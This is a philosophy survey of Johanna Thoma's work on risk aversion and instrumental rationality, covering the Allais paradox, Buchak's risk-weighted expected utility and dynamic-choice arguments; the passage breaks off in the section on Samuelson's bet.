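# Johanna Thoma on Risk Aversion and Instrumental Rationality

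## Before 2017: two accounts of risk aversion

Johanna Thoma is a philosopher of rational choice, ethics and economics who completed a doctorate at the University of Toronto in 2017 under Sergio Tenenbaum. Thoma taught at the London School of Economics from 2016 and has been professor of ethics at the University of Bayreuth since 2023.

Much of Thoma's work concerns risk aversion, the readiness to give up some average gain for safety. Nearly everyone shows it, for example by buying insurance or turning down a bet, but expected utility theory, the orthodox theory of rational choice, permits only one kind. Thoma asks whether that restriction follows from what it means to pursue one's ends rationally. She also asks whether the best-known philosophical rival, set out in Lara Buchak's *Risk and Rationality* (2013), does any better.

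The rationality at issue is instrumental rationality, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) defines as adopting suitable means to one's ends. In the Toronto dissertation *Advice for the Steady*, Thoma (2017) observes that most decision theorists take their subject to be only instrumental rationality, and that they seldom argue for this. On that assumption, a cautious choice can be irrational only because it serves the agent's own ends badly, and a general dislike of timidity is no objection to it.

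### Expected utility and the curve

The consequences of a choice are seldom certain. Decision theorists therefore describe an option as a prospect, an assignment of one outcome to each state the world might be in. A probability p for each state expresses how strongly the agent believes that it obtains, and a utility u for each outcome expresses, roughly for now, how good the outcome is by the agent's lights. The expected utility of an option A adds up the utilities of its outcomes O, each multiplied by the probability of the state S in which it comes about:

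EU(A) = p(S₁)·u(O₁) + p(S₂)·u(O₂) + … + p(Sₘ)·u(Oₘ)

According to expected utility theory, a rational agent chooses the option with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. In the handbook chapter *Decision Theory*, Thoma gives the example of someone deciding whether to live on a boat for a year. The boat has an even chance of being seaworthy. Living on it has utility 200 if it is seaworthy and 20 if it is not, so the expected utility of going is 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 20 = 110. Staying at home has utility 100 either way, so the agent should go.

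The formula has no separate term for risk. An agent who follows it can still be averse to risking money, because an extra dollar may matter less to someone who already has many. Economists call this diminishing marginal utility, and it makes the utility function less steep as wealth increases. Thoma (2019), in *Risk Aversion and the Long Run*, works out a case with the function u(m) = √m and an agent who owns $100. The agent is offered a bet that the economist Paul Samuelson once offered a colleague: a fair coin is tossed, with $100 lost on one side and $200 won on the other. Taking the bet would leave the agent with either nothing or $300. The bet gains $50 on average, but its expected utility is 0.5 × √0 + 0.5 × √300 ≈ 8.66, which is less than the √100 = 10 from refusing, so the agent refuses. Since 0.5 × √300 = √75, the bet is exactly as good for this agent as owning $75 for certain, and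 it would be rational to pay up to $25 to get out of it.

Some caution seems to have a different source. In *Risk and Tradeoffs*, Buchak describes two people who both prefer $50 to a coin toss between $100 and nothing. Alice needs $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more. Bob would get as much from the second $50 as from the first, but would rather have the guarantee than risk ending up with nothing. The curve explains Alice's preference. Bob's attitude is pure risk aversion, which is caution about attaining value itself, beyond what the diminishing value of money explains.

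Whether Bob can be rational according to expected utility theory depends on what utility is. Realists take it to be a psychological quantity, such as the strength of a desire, which an agent has independently of any choice between prospects. Suppose Bob's utilities for $0, $50 and $100 are 0, 1 and 2. The toss then has an expected utility of 1, the same as the sure $50, so strictly preferring the $50 is a mistake. We can't justify the preference by assigning Bob a concave utility function instead, because what Bob wants already determines the utilities.

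Constructivists take utility to be only a way of representing preferences. They rely on representation theorems. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published an early one in 1944, and Leonard Savage published another in 1954. Such a theorem shows that if an agent's preferences satisfy certain axioms, there is a utility function for which the agent always prefers the prospect with higher expected utility. On this view, Bob's preference for the $50 is rationally permissible and gives him a curved utility function like Alice's. But constructivists can't accept Bob's own explanation, because they have no measure of value, apart from preferences over prospects, that he could be cautious about.

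Thoma points out a drawback of the constructivist reading. An agent whose preferences satisfy the axioms already counts as maximizing expected utility, so advising the agent to maximize it amounts to requiring coherent preferences. The theory is easier to defend as an account of taking means to ends if utility is something real that the agent is trying to get. That is also the reading on which the theory condemns Bob.

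Expected utility theory also cannot accommodate everything people do, even though it allows any utility curve. Matthew Rabin and Richard Thaler showed in 2001 that this problem arises even with small bets. If an expected utility maximizer with diminishing marginal utility would refuse an even chance of losing $10 or winning $11 at any level of wealth, they must also refuse an even chance of losing $100 or winning any sum. An agent who refuses the first bet values the next $11 less than the last $10, so the utility of a further dollar must fall by at least an eleventh over every $21 of wealth. These falls compound, so by the time the agent is $1,000 richer, a further dollar adds about a hundredth of the utility it did before, and no prize is large enough to make up for losing $100.

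### The Allais choices

Rabin and Thaler's result assumes a whole pattern of refusals. The French economist Maurice Allais needed only two choices, which he published in 1953. The first is between these options:

- 1A: $1 million for certain
- 1B: an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing

The second is between these:

- 2A: a 10% chance of $5 million, otherwise nothing
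- 2B: an 11% chance of $1 million, otherwise nothing

Most people take 1A and 2A. The certain million seems too good to risk, but in the second choice a win is unlikely anyway, and a prize five times as large seems worth a chance of winning that is one percentage point lower. Suppose that a draw from 100 numbered tickets decides what each option pays.

| Option | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
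|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| 1B | $1 million | $5 million | $0 |
| 2A | $0 | $5 million | $0 |
| 2B | $0 | $1 million | $1 million |

If one of the first 89 tickets comes up, 1A and 1B pay the same, and so do 2A and 2B. On the remaining eleven tickets, 1A is identical to 2B, and 1B is identical to 2A. Savage's sure-thing principle states that if one option is at least as good as another whether or not an event occurs, it is at least as good overall. If one of tickets 90 to 100 comes up, each pair offers a certain million or ten chances in eleven of five million. If the agent finds the million at least as good in that event, 2B is at least as good as 2A overall, which contradicts the preference for 2A. If the agent finds the gamble at least as good, 1B is at least as good as 1A overall, which contradicts the preference for 1A. The agent therefore cannot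 hold both preferences without violating the principle.

No assignment of utilities is consistent with both preferences, because preferring 1A to 1B requires that 0.11·u($1 million) exceed 0.10·u($5 million) + 0.01·u($0), and preferring 2A to 2B requires the reverse. The Allais preferences are therefore as much a problem for constructivists as for realists.

The principle is one form of a more general requirement, separability, which says that what happens in one set of states contributes to a prospect's value independently of what happens in the others. Expected utility satisfies this requirement because each state adds its own term to the sum. Some defenders of the theory respond to apparent violations by describing the outcomes more fully. In an example from the economist Mark Machina, 99 tickets out of 100 win a trip to Venice, and the agent chooses whether the last brings a film about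 Venice or an evening of boredom. Someone who normally likes such films may still choose the boredom, because the film would make missing the trip feel worse. Thoma accepts that a film watched in disappointment is a different outcome, which removes the violation. Redescribing the outcomes is less convincing for Allais, because a person may want the million to *be* certain, not merely to feel certain of it, and certainty is a property of the option as a whole. The method is also risky, because almost any set of choices can be made to satisfy the axioms if agents may split outcomes as finely as they like.

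Others hold that the common preferences are irrational. Savage and the philosopher John Broome argued that reasons for choosing one act over another must come from states in which the two acts differ, and the acts do not differ on tickets 1 to 89. Broome conceded that this argument assumes that reasons are separable. He also suggested that if rationality is instrumental, every reason for an act must derive from what it would be like to have performed it in one state or another. On this view, which Thoma finds somewhat more promising, certainty cannot count in favour of 1A, because it is not a feature of any single state. In another defence of separability, the agent learns something about the ticket before choosing, which turns the paradox into a problem about sequences of choices.

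### Buchak's formula

Buchak's alternative starts from another way of writing expected utility. For a prospect with a worse outcome of utility u₁ and a better one of utility u₂, which has probability p, the expected utility equals u₁ + p(u₂ − u₁). The agent is sure of the minimum and has a chance p of the improvement. Buchak replaces p in this expression by r(p), where r is the agent's risk function. It turns probabilities into weights, with r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1, and it never falls as p rises. For prospects with more outcomes, let u₁ to uₙ be their utilities from worst to best. Risk-weighted expected utility is then

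REU = u₁ + Σ (i = 2 to n) r(p(u ≥ uᵢ))(uᵢ − uᵢ₋₁)

where p(u ≥ uᵢ) is the probability of doing at least as well as uᵢ. Richard Pettigrew, in *Buchak on risk and rationality*, draws the sum as a stack of horizontal slabs. The height of each slab is a step up in utility, and its width is the weight on reaching that step. The bottom slab always has full width. If r(p) is smaller than p, the slabs above it shrink and the agent is risk averse. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility.

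Buchak's standard example of a risk-averse function is r(p) = p². If Bob's utility equals money, his toss between $100 and nothing then has a value of 0 + 0.5² × 100 = 25, compared with 50 for the sure $50. For the Allais choices, Buchak's book uses utilities of 0 for nothing, 1 for $1 million and 2 for $5 million. The value of 1B is r(0.99) × 1 + r(0.10) × 1 = 0.9801 + 0.01 = 0.9901, and the other figures are calculated the same way.

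| Option | Expected utility | REU with r(p) = p² |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | 1 | 1 |
| 1B | 1.09 | 0.9901 |
| 2A | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| 2B | 0.11 | 0.0121 |

An expected utility maximizer with these utilities takes 1B and 2A. The REU maximizer takes 1A and 2A, as most people do. The two maximizers choose differently because they give different weight to one percentage point. For the REU maximizer, raising the chance of at least a million from 99% to 100% adds 0.0199 to its weight, whereas raising it from 10% to 11% adds only 0.0021. On expected utility theory, both add 0.01.

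With the risk function r(p) = p², a prospect's REU equals the expected utility of the worse of two independent draws from it. The probability that both draws reach at least uᵢ is p(u ≥ uᵢ)², which is the weight r gives to the step up to uᵢ. For Bob's toss, the worse of two results is nothing three times out of four and $100 once, which averages $25. The agent still receives only one draw, and the second is a device for calculation. The comparison shows how strong this degree of caution is, and why it lowers a prospect's value only slightly when all the outcomes are close together.

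A single choice may not show which kind of caution produced it. An REU maximizer who owns $100, values every dollar equally and has r(p) = p² values accepting Samuelson's bet at 0.25 × $300 = $75, the same as the agent with the square-root function. Both refuse, since refusing leaves them with $100. If they each have $1,000, they choose differently. The square-root agent accepts, because the expected utility of the bet is now about 32.3, against 31.6 for refusing. The REU maximizer still counts the bet as a loss of $25, and would do so at any level of wealth.

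REU theory gives up the sure-thing principle, as the Allais example illustrates. On tickets 90 to 100 alone, 1B offers a 10/11 chance of $5 million, which has the value r(10/11) × 2 ≈ 1.65, compared with 1 for the certain $1 million from 1A. So 1B is better on those tickets and equally good on the rest, yet the agent prefers 1A overall. Buchak keeps the weaker requirement of state-wise dominance, that an agent prefer an option whose outcome is at least as good in every state and better in some. This requirement does not apply here, because 1A does better on ticket 100.

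In his review of *Risk and Rationality*, Arif Ahmed objects that the best reasons for accepting dominance in single states are also reasons for accepting it in larger events. Suppose someone prefers lottery ticket X to lottery ticket Y. One bet pays X if a coin lands heads, another pays Y, and both pay the same fee on tails. The first bet seems the obvious choice, but REU theory doesn't guarantee that this person will prefer it. The example is persuasive while X and Y are unspecified. But if X is the gamble on five million, Y is a certain million, and an 89% chance of a million replaces the fee on tails, the example becomes the first Allais choice, in which most people choose the certain million. Ahmed has therefore identified a principle that Buchak must reject, but anyone who finds the Allais preferences reasonable already rejects it.

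### What the risk function stands for

Easwaran (2026) notes in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility* that Buchak's theory is formally identical to one that the economist John Quiggin published in 1982 to describe behaviour. Buchak's contribution is a theory of rational choice, and its success depends on how its parts are interpreted. Utilities represent the agent's ends, and probabilities represent the agent's beliefs. The risk function measures how the agent pursues ends that cannot all be secured at once, and in particular how much chance of something better the agent will give up to avoid something worse. It is neither a belief that things will turn out badly nor a desire for safety alongside other desires.

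Buchak argues that people's ends and beliefs alone don't settle which option is the more effective means to those ends. Two people may agree about how good and how likely every outcome is, yet one may think a guaranteed moderate success is the more effective way to get what they both want, while the other prefers a small chance of a great success. Expected utility theorists hold that rationality requires everyone to have the same risk function, r(p) = p. Buchak sees no more reason for rationality to require this than to require everyone to have the same utility function.

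Pettigrew argues on the realist's behalf that if utility covers everything an agent cares about, the agent should rank options by the best available estimate of their utility. He draws on results of the mathematician Bruno de Finetti, which show that the expectation is more accurate than any other weighted sum, however things turn out. Easwaran regards treating a prospect's value as an estimate as a formal convenience. On Buchak's conception of means and ends, every possible improvement must count for something, but it need not count in proportion to its probability. Pettigrew's argument may well settle which number is the best estimate, but it does not show that an agent has to rank prospects by that number, which is the step Buchak rejects.

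In Thoma's account of the theory, the risk function also describes a more or less stable character trait, somewhere between the virtues of prudence and venturesomeness, that a person shows across risky choices. Much of the theory's power to explain choices depends on this stability. If r could change from one decision to the next, some risk function would fit almost any pattern of caution, and calling the person prudent would not explain that pattern.

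## 2017 and 2018: does instrumental rationality require separability?

Someone with Allais preferences may not care that they violate an axiom, and may regard consistency as mere tidiness. Expected utility theorists would have a better answer if they could show that people who violate the axiom serve their own ends badly. In the dissertation *Advice for the Steady*, Thoma asks whether they can show this for three core requirements of orthodox theory: choosing what one most prefers, having preferences that do not run in a circle, and having separable preferences. Thoma concludes that they can, but only for people who want their dispositions to choose to remain stable over time and across contexts, who are the "steady" of the title. Thoma finds that other people can serve their ends just as well without meeting the requirements.

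The money pump, a standard argument against circular preferences, illustrates the difficulty. Suppose a tenant prefers apartment B to A, C to B, and A to C. Starting with A, the tenant accepts a free exchange for B and another for C, then pays $25 to get A back. The tenant could have avoided losing the $25 by refusing one of the exchanges, so the loss shows that the series of choices was a mistake, but not that the tenant must correct it by changing preferences. Many philosophers nevertheless conclude that the tenant's preferences should not be circular.

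Thoma finds the same gap in the best argument for separability, and *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) focuses on it. The article's argument depends on the standard of instrumental rationality, meaning the attitudes that fix an agent's ends and by which we judge the agent's choices.

### The dynamic Allais problem

In Thoma's example, adapted from Machina, an agent called Frieda has the Allais preferences for 1A over 1B and 2A over 2B. She chooses only after learning whether the winning ticket is among numbers 1–89 or numbers 90–100. If it is among the first 89, she has no choice to make and receives $1 million in the first problem and nothing in the second. If it is among the last 11, she chooses between $1 million for certain and a 10/11 chance of $5 million.

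Once Frieda knows that the ticket is among the last eleven, her situation is the same in both problems. Suppose she then prefers the certain million. In the first problem, choosing it gives her 1A, as she wanted. In the second, it gives her 2B, an 11% chance of a million overall, although she preferred 2A at the outset.

An agent who preferred the gamble at that point would have the opposite problem. The REU maximizer in Buchak's version of the Allais choices has this preference, and ends up with 2A as intended, but also with 1B instead of 1A. Anyone who treats the two remaining choices alike must depart from one of the Allais preferences, and a similar problem arises for every violation of separability.

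The economist Peter Hammond used such problems to argue for expected utility theory in *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility* (1988). His argument relies on two requirements. The first is sophisticated choice. An agent predicts their later choices, working backwards from the last, and at each point takes the prospect they most prefer among those still open given these predictions. The second, which Hammond calls consequentialism, is that the timing of choices should make no difference, so an agent should end up with the prospect they would have picked if they had settled the whole plan at the start.

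Together, these requirements rule out the Allais preferences. A sophisticated agent makes the same choice in both problems after learning that the ticket is among the last eleven. Under the second requirement, the agent must make the corresponding choices when deciding in advance, so an agent who chooses 1A must also choose 2B, and one who chooses 1B must also choose 2A. Hammond proved that, under some technical assumptions, an agent who meets both requirements must maximize expected utility.

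In *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability*, Thoma objects that the two requirements are plausible only on different views of Frieda's ends. Suppose her preferences among the prospects currently open to her determine her ends. Then she should take the certain million, because 2A as a whole is no longer available. She would have preferred 2A earlier, but that gives her no reason to act differently now. Sophisticated choice is therefore rational, and consequentialism is not required.

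Suppose instead that Frieda's preferences among the original prospects still fix her ends. She still has those preferences, and the gamble serves them better, so consequentialism is now reasonable but sophisticated choice is not. Machina seems to favour something like this view, on which a risk a person has already borne still matters even though nothing came of it. We could also count both sets of preferences among Frieda's ends, but then her ends conflict and she should find a compromise. She need not change her preferences to remove the conflict.

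This is a strong reply to Hammond. A theory of taking means to ends has no basis for criticizing the ends themselves, so any objection to an agent whose ends conflict in this way would have to rest on something else.

### Paying for a commitment

A second version of the argument avoids this reply. Frieda can pay a small sum, say $1,000, to commit herself to the gamble before any information arrives in the second problem. She then has three courses of action.

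| Course of action | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay, with the gamble fixed | −$1,000 | $4,999,000 | −$1,000 |
| Do not pay, then gamble | $0 | $5 million | $0 |
| Do not pay, then take the million | $0 | $1 million | $1 million |

If Frieda is sophisticated, she predicts that without the commitment she will take the million. She therefore compares the first row, which is 2A minus the fee, with the third, which is 2B. Since she strictly prefers 2A to 2B, she will pay if the fee is small enough. Yet the second row leaves her $1,000 better off than the first whichever ticket comes up. Her course of action violates state-wise dominance, although neither of her individual choices does. As the philosopher Katie Steele also noted, this result is stronger than Hammond's. In every state, Frieda gets less money than she could have had, so we can criticize her without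 appealing to her preferences among prospects.

Critics have answered the dynamic argument in two ways. Teddy Seidenfeld argues that Frieda makes no mistake, because the second row is not available to someone who knows that she will take the million. Edward McClennen holds that it is available, and that Frieda should be resolute. A resolute agent picks the best plan at the start and carries it out, even if she later prefers something else. Frieda would then decline the commitment and gamble anyway, and could keep her Allais preferences.

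Thoma agrees with McClennen that the second row is available. In the dissertation, Thoma points out that nothing external prevents the agent from gambling later. The only obstacle is the agent's own sophistication, and Seidenfeld cannot appeal to that without first showing that rationality requires it.

### Are prospects ends or means?

Thoma's main argument in *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* is a dilemma about whether an agent's attitudes to prospects belong to the standard of instrumental rationality. If they do, Frieda may care about facing a certain prospect for its own sake, and not only about how much money she receives. We then cannot show that her choices are irrational, because they may serve an end that the theory gives us no grounds to criticize.

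The first alternative also has a serious drawback, because it removes the defence of state-wise dominance. Someone who wants certainty strongly enough could choose $10 for sure over a coin toss that pays $20 or $30. In Thoma's own example, a person tosses a coin to decide which of two friends gets some candy. The person could add extra candy at no cost, but only if the friend on the left wins. Someone who wants the friends to have equal chances of equally good outcomes may refuse, even though adding the candy makes one outcome better and none worse. For any proposed rule about how preferences among prospects should depend on preferences among outcomes, we can imagine an agent whose desires about prospects lead them to violate it.

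H. Orri Stefánsson and Richard Bradley hold the less extreme view that the chance of a good outcome can be valuable in itself. Thoma doubts that this helps, because if people may value chances for their own sake, instrumental rationality gives them no reason to value a larger chance more than a smaller one.

On the second alternative, only attitudes to outcomes count, and prospects are means to outcomes. This gives state-wise dominance an obvious defence, since violating it leaves the agent with outcomes that are no better in any state and worse in some. It also explains what is wrong with paying the fee. But it does not require Frieda to adopt separable preferences. She can decline the commitment and later gamble, against her preference at that time, or she can decline it against her initial preference and later take the million. Neither course is worse than another in every state, so neither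 involves a sure loss.

The argument for separability succeeds only if Frieda's conduct is irrational and separable preferences are the only remedy. According to Thoma, no single standard supports both claims. If attitudes to prospects are ends, we cannot establish that her conduct is irrational, and if only outcomes count, separable preferences are not the only remedy.

### The Cookie Monster

The second half of the dilemma depends on what Thoma calls a presumption of permissiveness. If only outcomes are ends, instrumental rationality allows an agent any attitude to prospects that respects state-wise dominance and avoids extreme caution or recklessness. Anyone who proposes a further requirement has to argue for it.

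Thoma uses the example of the Cookie Monster, who wants only cookies and likes each one equally. It can keep 40 cookies or give them up for a coin toss that yields 100 or nothing. The toss averages 50 cookies, so a realist about utility will say the Cookie Monster must take it. Thoma thinks nothing in the desire for cookies makes the toss the better means of satisfying it. Keeping the 40 cookies is certain to satisfy the desire to some extent, whereas the toss might satisfy it much more or not at all.

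Constructivists can agree, because they can represent a preference for the 40 cookies with a curved utility function. The presumption is therefore compatible with expected utility theory describing some rational agents. It only means that we need further argument to conclude that the theory must describe every rational agent.

The exclusion of extreme attitudes is less secure. Thoma suggests that it may be irrational to give up 99 cookies for the same toss, but state-wise dominance does not forbid this, because the toss might pay one cookie more. Her suggestion must therefore rely on some other idea of what makes a means effective, and a realist can propose that it is the average. That would explain the verdict about 99 cookies, but so would a vaguer limit that leaves the choice about 40 open. The example therefore supports the presumption without proving it, and Pettigrew's argument that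 agents should rank options by the best estimate of their utility might still meet the burden of proof.

### Acting against a preference

Isaac Levi, Patrick Maher and Steele all doubt that it can be instrumentally rational to choose against one's own preference. Thoma thinks this doubt comes from treating preferences among prospects as ends. If Frieda's only end is money, both the million and the gamble are acceptable means to it, and her preference for one does not make choosing the other irrational.

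Temptation differs from Frieda's case because it changes which outcome a person prefers. Someone may plan to watch one episode of a series but, after watching it, prefer the outcome in which they watch another. To resist, they would have to choose an outcome they now like less, and so act against an attitude that does belong to the standard. When Frieda gambles, she acts only against a preference about how to pursue money. Thoma thinks rationality may even require her to gamble if that is how she avoids the sure loss and the risk is not extreme.

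The reply assumes that an agent can choose against a preference. If a preference is just a disposition to choose, as some theorists hold, then an agent who gambles cannot have preferred the million at that moment. In the dissertation, Thoma accepts that this changes the description of the case but not the result. The agent could have Allais preferences most of the time and change them briefly when keeping them would lead to a sure loss.

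An agent who makes such changes takes the certain million on some occasions and the same gamble on others, depending on what came before. This is a drawback for someone who desires stability, meaning that they want to treat the same choice in the same way wherever it arises. Separable preferences avoid both this drawback and the sure loss, and the agent's other desires do not count against them, so such an agent has an instrumental reason to adopt them. But instrumental rationality cannot require anyone to desire stability, so the defence of separability remains conditional on having that desire.

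### Redescribing the outcomes

Another defence of orthodoxy is to deny that Allais preferences violate separability. In *Buchak on risk and rationality III*, Pettigrew assigns utilities to pairs of an outcome and the act that produced it, so $1 million from 1A and $1 million from 1B can have different utilities. He calculates the new utility by dividing the weight that REU theory gives an outcome by the outcome's probability, then multiplying by its original utility.

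For 1B with r(p) = p², the weight on $1 million is 0.99² − 0.10² = 0.9701 and its probability is 0.89, so its utility rises from 1 to about 1.09. The weight on $5 million is 0.01 and its probability is 0.10, so its utility falls from 2 to 0.2. Winning nothing still has utility 0. The expected utility of 1B is therefore 0.89 × 1.09 + 0.10 × 0.2 ≈ 0.99, the same as its REU, and an expected utility maximizer can prefer 1A.

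Buchak objects that if every outcome belongs to only one act, we can't infer an agent's utilities for the outcomes of some acts from the agent's choices between others. Pettigrew answers that a single risk function determines all the new utilities. Buchak also objects that the method confuses means with ends. Pettigrew replies that people do care how an outcome comes about, and borrows an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which someone thinks a death is worse if they cause it than if others do.

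The new utilities are hard to accept as a description of what people want. Pettigrew explains that a risk-averse person values the top prize in a gamble less than the same prize received for certain, because they know how lucky they were to win it. This might explain why $5 million from 1B is worth less than a guaranteed $5 million, but not why it should be worth less than $1 million from 1B, as the figures of 0.2 and 1.09 imply.

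Thoma objects more generally in *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* that redescribing outcomes to make preferences separable helps the orthodox theory only if we already have a reason to think that rational preferences must be separable. Pettigrew's version also permits exactly the same preferences as REU theory, so it keeps the expected utility formula by giving up the disputed restriction on risk aversion.

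### Preferences as summaries

Thoma did not endorse either standard in 2018. She takes a more definite position in *Preferences* (2024), a discussion of Chrisoula Andreou's book *Choosing Well* (2023). Andreou agrees that agents with circular preferences may sometimes have to choose against them. One of her main cases is Warren Quinn's puzzle of the self-torturer, who gets more money for each move to a slightly more painful setting. The self-torturer prefers every setting to the one before, but prefers the first setting to the last, where the pain is torture. To solve the puzzle, Andreou argues that instrumental rationality also depends on whether the agent regards an option as good, okay or terrible, and that a series of choices should not end in a lower category than necessary.

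Thoma replies that preferences alone can rule out the bad results if we apply them to the whole series. She uses a rule from the theory of tournaments. One option covers another if the agent prefers it both to that option and to everything that option beats. The rule forbids ending up with a covered option. In the money pump, the tenant prefers apartment A to apartment A minus $25, and both beat only C among the other two apartments. Apartment A therefore covers apartment A minus $25, so the rule forbids the tenant from ending up with A minus $25.

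Thoma nevertheless rejects preferences as the ultimate standard, because they can be mistaken by the agent's own lights. People usually form a preference between options only after considering the reasons for and against each, and they can make errors in doing so. Someone might even prefer an option that is worse in one respect and better in none, and it would be odd to say that rationality then requires choosing it. Thoma finds further, weaker support in behavioural welfare economics, where economists try to work out what people would have preferred without such errors. On her view, the true standard consists of partial attitudes, which are attitudes to particular features of an option, such as wanting less pain or more money. Andreou's categories also summarise these attitudes, and an agent can get them wrong in the same way.

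This supports the claim that Frieda need not always follow her preferences, since they only summarize what she cares about. But it does not settle which features may count toward the standard. Frieda might want certainty as directly as she wants money. If the standard includes that desire, state-wise dominance again has no general defence. To keep state-wise dominance, Thoma would also have to exclude attitudes to features of prospects, and the 2018 article adopts that restriction only for the sake of argument.

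## From 2017: the dispute over risk-weighted expected utility

Since 2017 Thoma has argued that REU theory is not the right account of people who lack separable preferences, even if instrumental rationality does not require such preferences. She objects that the theory permits people's ordinary caution only if they ignore most of the uncertainty in their lives, and that, by the theory's own standards, they have reason not to ignore it.

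### A million dollars is also a gamble

A small-world decision problem is a simplified description of a choice, and a grand-world problem includes everything that could matter to the agent. Expected utility theory gives the same answer to both, as long as the utility of each simplified outcome is the average of the possibilities it covers, but REU theory can give different answers. For example, with r(p) = p², a prospect with three equally likely outcomes of utility 0, 1 and 2 has an REU of (2/3)² + (1/3)² = 5/9. If the two lower outcomes are merged into one, the merged outcome is worth the REU of an even chance of 0 or 1, which is 1/4. The prospect is then a 2/3 chance of 1/4 and a 1/3 chance of 2, and its REU falls to 1/4 + (1/3)² × 7/4 = 4/9, although only its description has changed.

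Buchak accepts that her theory therefore applies to grand-world problems, where a sum of money is not a final outcome. In *Replies to Commentators*, Buchak (2017) gives the example of $200 spent on a bicycle, which may make the buyer fitter or lead to an injury. Someone who receives $1 million may likewise go on to have a wonderful life or a miserable one.

Thoma and the philosopher Jonathan Weisberg built this uncertainty into the Allais choices. They replaced each prize with a normal distribution, or bell curve, centred on the utility Buchak had given it (0 for nothing, 1 for $1 million and 2 for $5 million). They set the standard deviation at 0.2, a modest allowance for luck. The million is then worth five standard deviations, so the agent is almost certain that life without it will be worse than the life they would expect with it.

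| Option | REU with fixed prizes | REU with uncertain prizes |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | 1 | 0.887 |
| 1B | 0.9901 | 0.900 |
| 2A | 0.02 | −0.073 |
| 2B | 0.0121 | −0.079 |

The REU maximizer now prefers 1B to 1A and still prefers 2A to 2B, just as an expected utility maximizer with these utilities does.

The uncertainty lowers the value of the supposedly safe option, 1A, more than that of 1B. Under REU theory with r(p) = p², a prospect is worth the average of the worse of two draws from it. In 1A both draws give the million, so luck in the rest of life always decides which draw is worse, and this takes 0.113 off the value. In 1B the two draws give different prizes about 20% of the time. When they do, the draw with the smaller prize is almost always the worse one, whatever else happens, so the extra uncertainty takes off almost nothing. On average, 1B loses only 0.090. Without the uncertainty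 1A was ahead by just 0.0099, so the order reverses. With this risk function, 1A stays ahead only if the standard deviation is below about 0.09.

Thoma and Weisberg looked for other settings that would restore the Allais preferences. They tried risk functions of the form r(p) = pˣ, where a larger x means more caution. At a standard deviation of 0.2, no value of x works, because as x rises the agent switches from 2A to 2B before switching from 1B to 1A. At 0.19, x must be between 2.5 and 2.6. At 0.1, anything from 2.05 to almost 2.9 works, but the agent must then be more than 99.999999999999999999999% sure that life with the million will be better than the life they would expect without it. The agent must also be very cautious. Even at x = 2, someone who values every dollar equally refuses an even chance of losing $100 or winning $299.

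A million dollars also protects people against misfortune, so Thoma and Weisberg tried giving the larger prizes a smaller spread. Again only a few combinations worked, all with very little uncertainty attached to the two prizes. They add that such a model might yield the right preferences for the wrong reason. People take 1A because they are sure to get the million, whereas in the model 1A would be preferable because of the financial security it brings later.

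### Buchak's two replies

Buchak first proposes a different model, in which $5 million is worth 1.3 times as much as $1 million. She suggests that the ratio is below 2 for most people, and points out that a logarithmic utility function gives this result for anyone who starts with less than about $333,000. On that function, though, the ratio falls to 1.3 only for someone who starts with about $5,000. She also skews the distributions, so that life with the million will probably be very good, with a long tail of worse possibilities, while life without it will probably be fine, with a long tail of better ones. Buchak reports that r(p) = p² then yields the Allais preferences with a spread of up to 0.17.

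In a 2020 rejoinder, Thoma and Weisberg point out a technical error. The 0.17 figure is the scale parameter of the skewed distributions, which equals the standard deviation only when there is no skew. The true standard deviation is 0.106, almost the same as the 0.1 that Buchak had agreed was too small. On these distributions, the chance that life with the million turns out no better than one would expect without it is about 3 in 10 million. They calculate that Weisberg's chance of dying prematurely in the coming year is about 4,000 times greater. They also see no reason for the skew, because a million dollars makes the best possibilities more likely as well as the worst less likely.

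Buchak also replies, without relying on a model, that the Allais choices are a thought experiment in which people should take the prizes at face value, just as someone considering whether to divert a runaway trolley should not propose jumping onto the tracks instead. In her view, people who really face the simple choices are reasoning soundly, in a way that REU theory captures, while people who face the complicated ones are misapplying reasoning that is sound elsewhere. She cites a small 2003 study by Adam Oliver, in which 14 of 38 people showed Allais-type preferences about health. Seven of the 14 explained both choices, and five of those seven gave reasons that at least partly matched her theory.

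Thoma and Weisberg answer that the idealization is far more extreme than it looks. The prize would have to be valuable in itself, and people would have to imagine that nothing else they care about is or ever will be uncertain. Someone who wins a holiday, for example, still faces a small risk of dying every day. They also ask why we should trust people's intuitions about the ideal case when people have the same intuitions about real choices, where Buchak grants that the reasoning may be misapplied.

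Buchak's reply preserves her claim about reasoning, which is that expected utility theory leaves out a coherent way of pursuing ends that gives more weight to worse outcomes. But *Risk and Rationality* was also meant to show that ordinary cautious people are rational, and with this reply Buchak gives up that aim wherever their actual choices resemble the complicated ones.

### Samuelson's colleague

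The bell curves in this model represent everything else that might happen to a person. *Risk Aversion and the Long Run* focuses on one part of this, the other risky choices the person will make.

Samuelson's colleague refused a coin toss in which he would either win $200 or lose $100, but said he would accept a hundred such tosses. Both answers seem sensible. A hundred tosses bring in $5,000 on average, and the chance of an overall loss is less than one in 2,000.

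Samuelson proved that an expected utility maximizer who would refuse a single toss at every level of wealth they might reach along the way must also refuse the series of 100. Whatever the results of the first 99 tosses, such a person would prefer to skip the last. They therefore prefer 99 tosses to 100, 98 to 99, and so on down to none. The proof doesn't apply to someone who would accept the toss once they were richer, but Thoma thinks the colleague's answers are reasonable even if he would still refuse it then.

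REU theory seems to do better. If the colleague values every dollar equally and has r(p) = p², one toss is again worth −$25. Two tosses can end at −$200, $100 or $400, and are worth −200 + (0.75² + 0.25²) × 300 = −12.5 dollars.

| Tosses | Average gain | REU | REU per toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50 | −25 | −25 |
| 2 | $100 | −12.5 | −6.25 |
| 3 | $150 | 9.375 | 3.125 |
| 100 | $5,000 | about 4,155 | about 42 |

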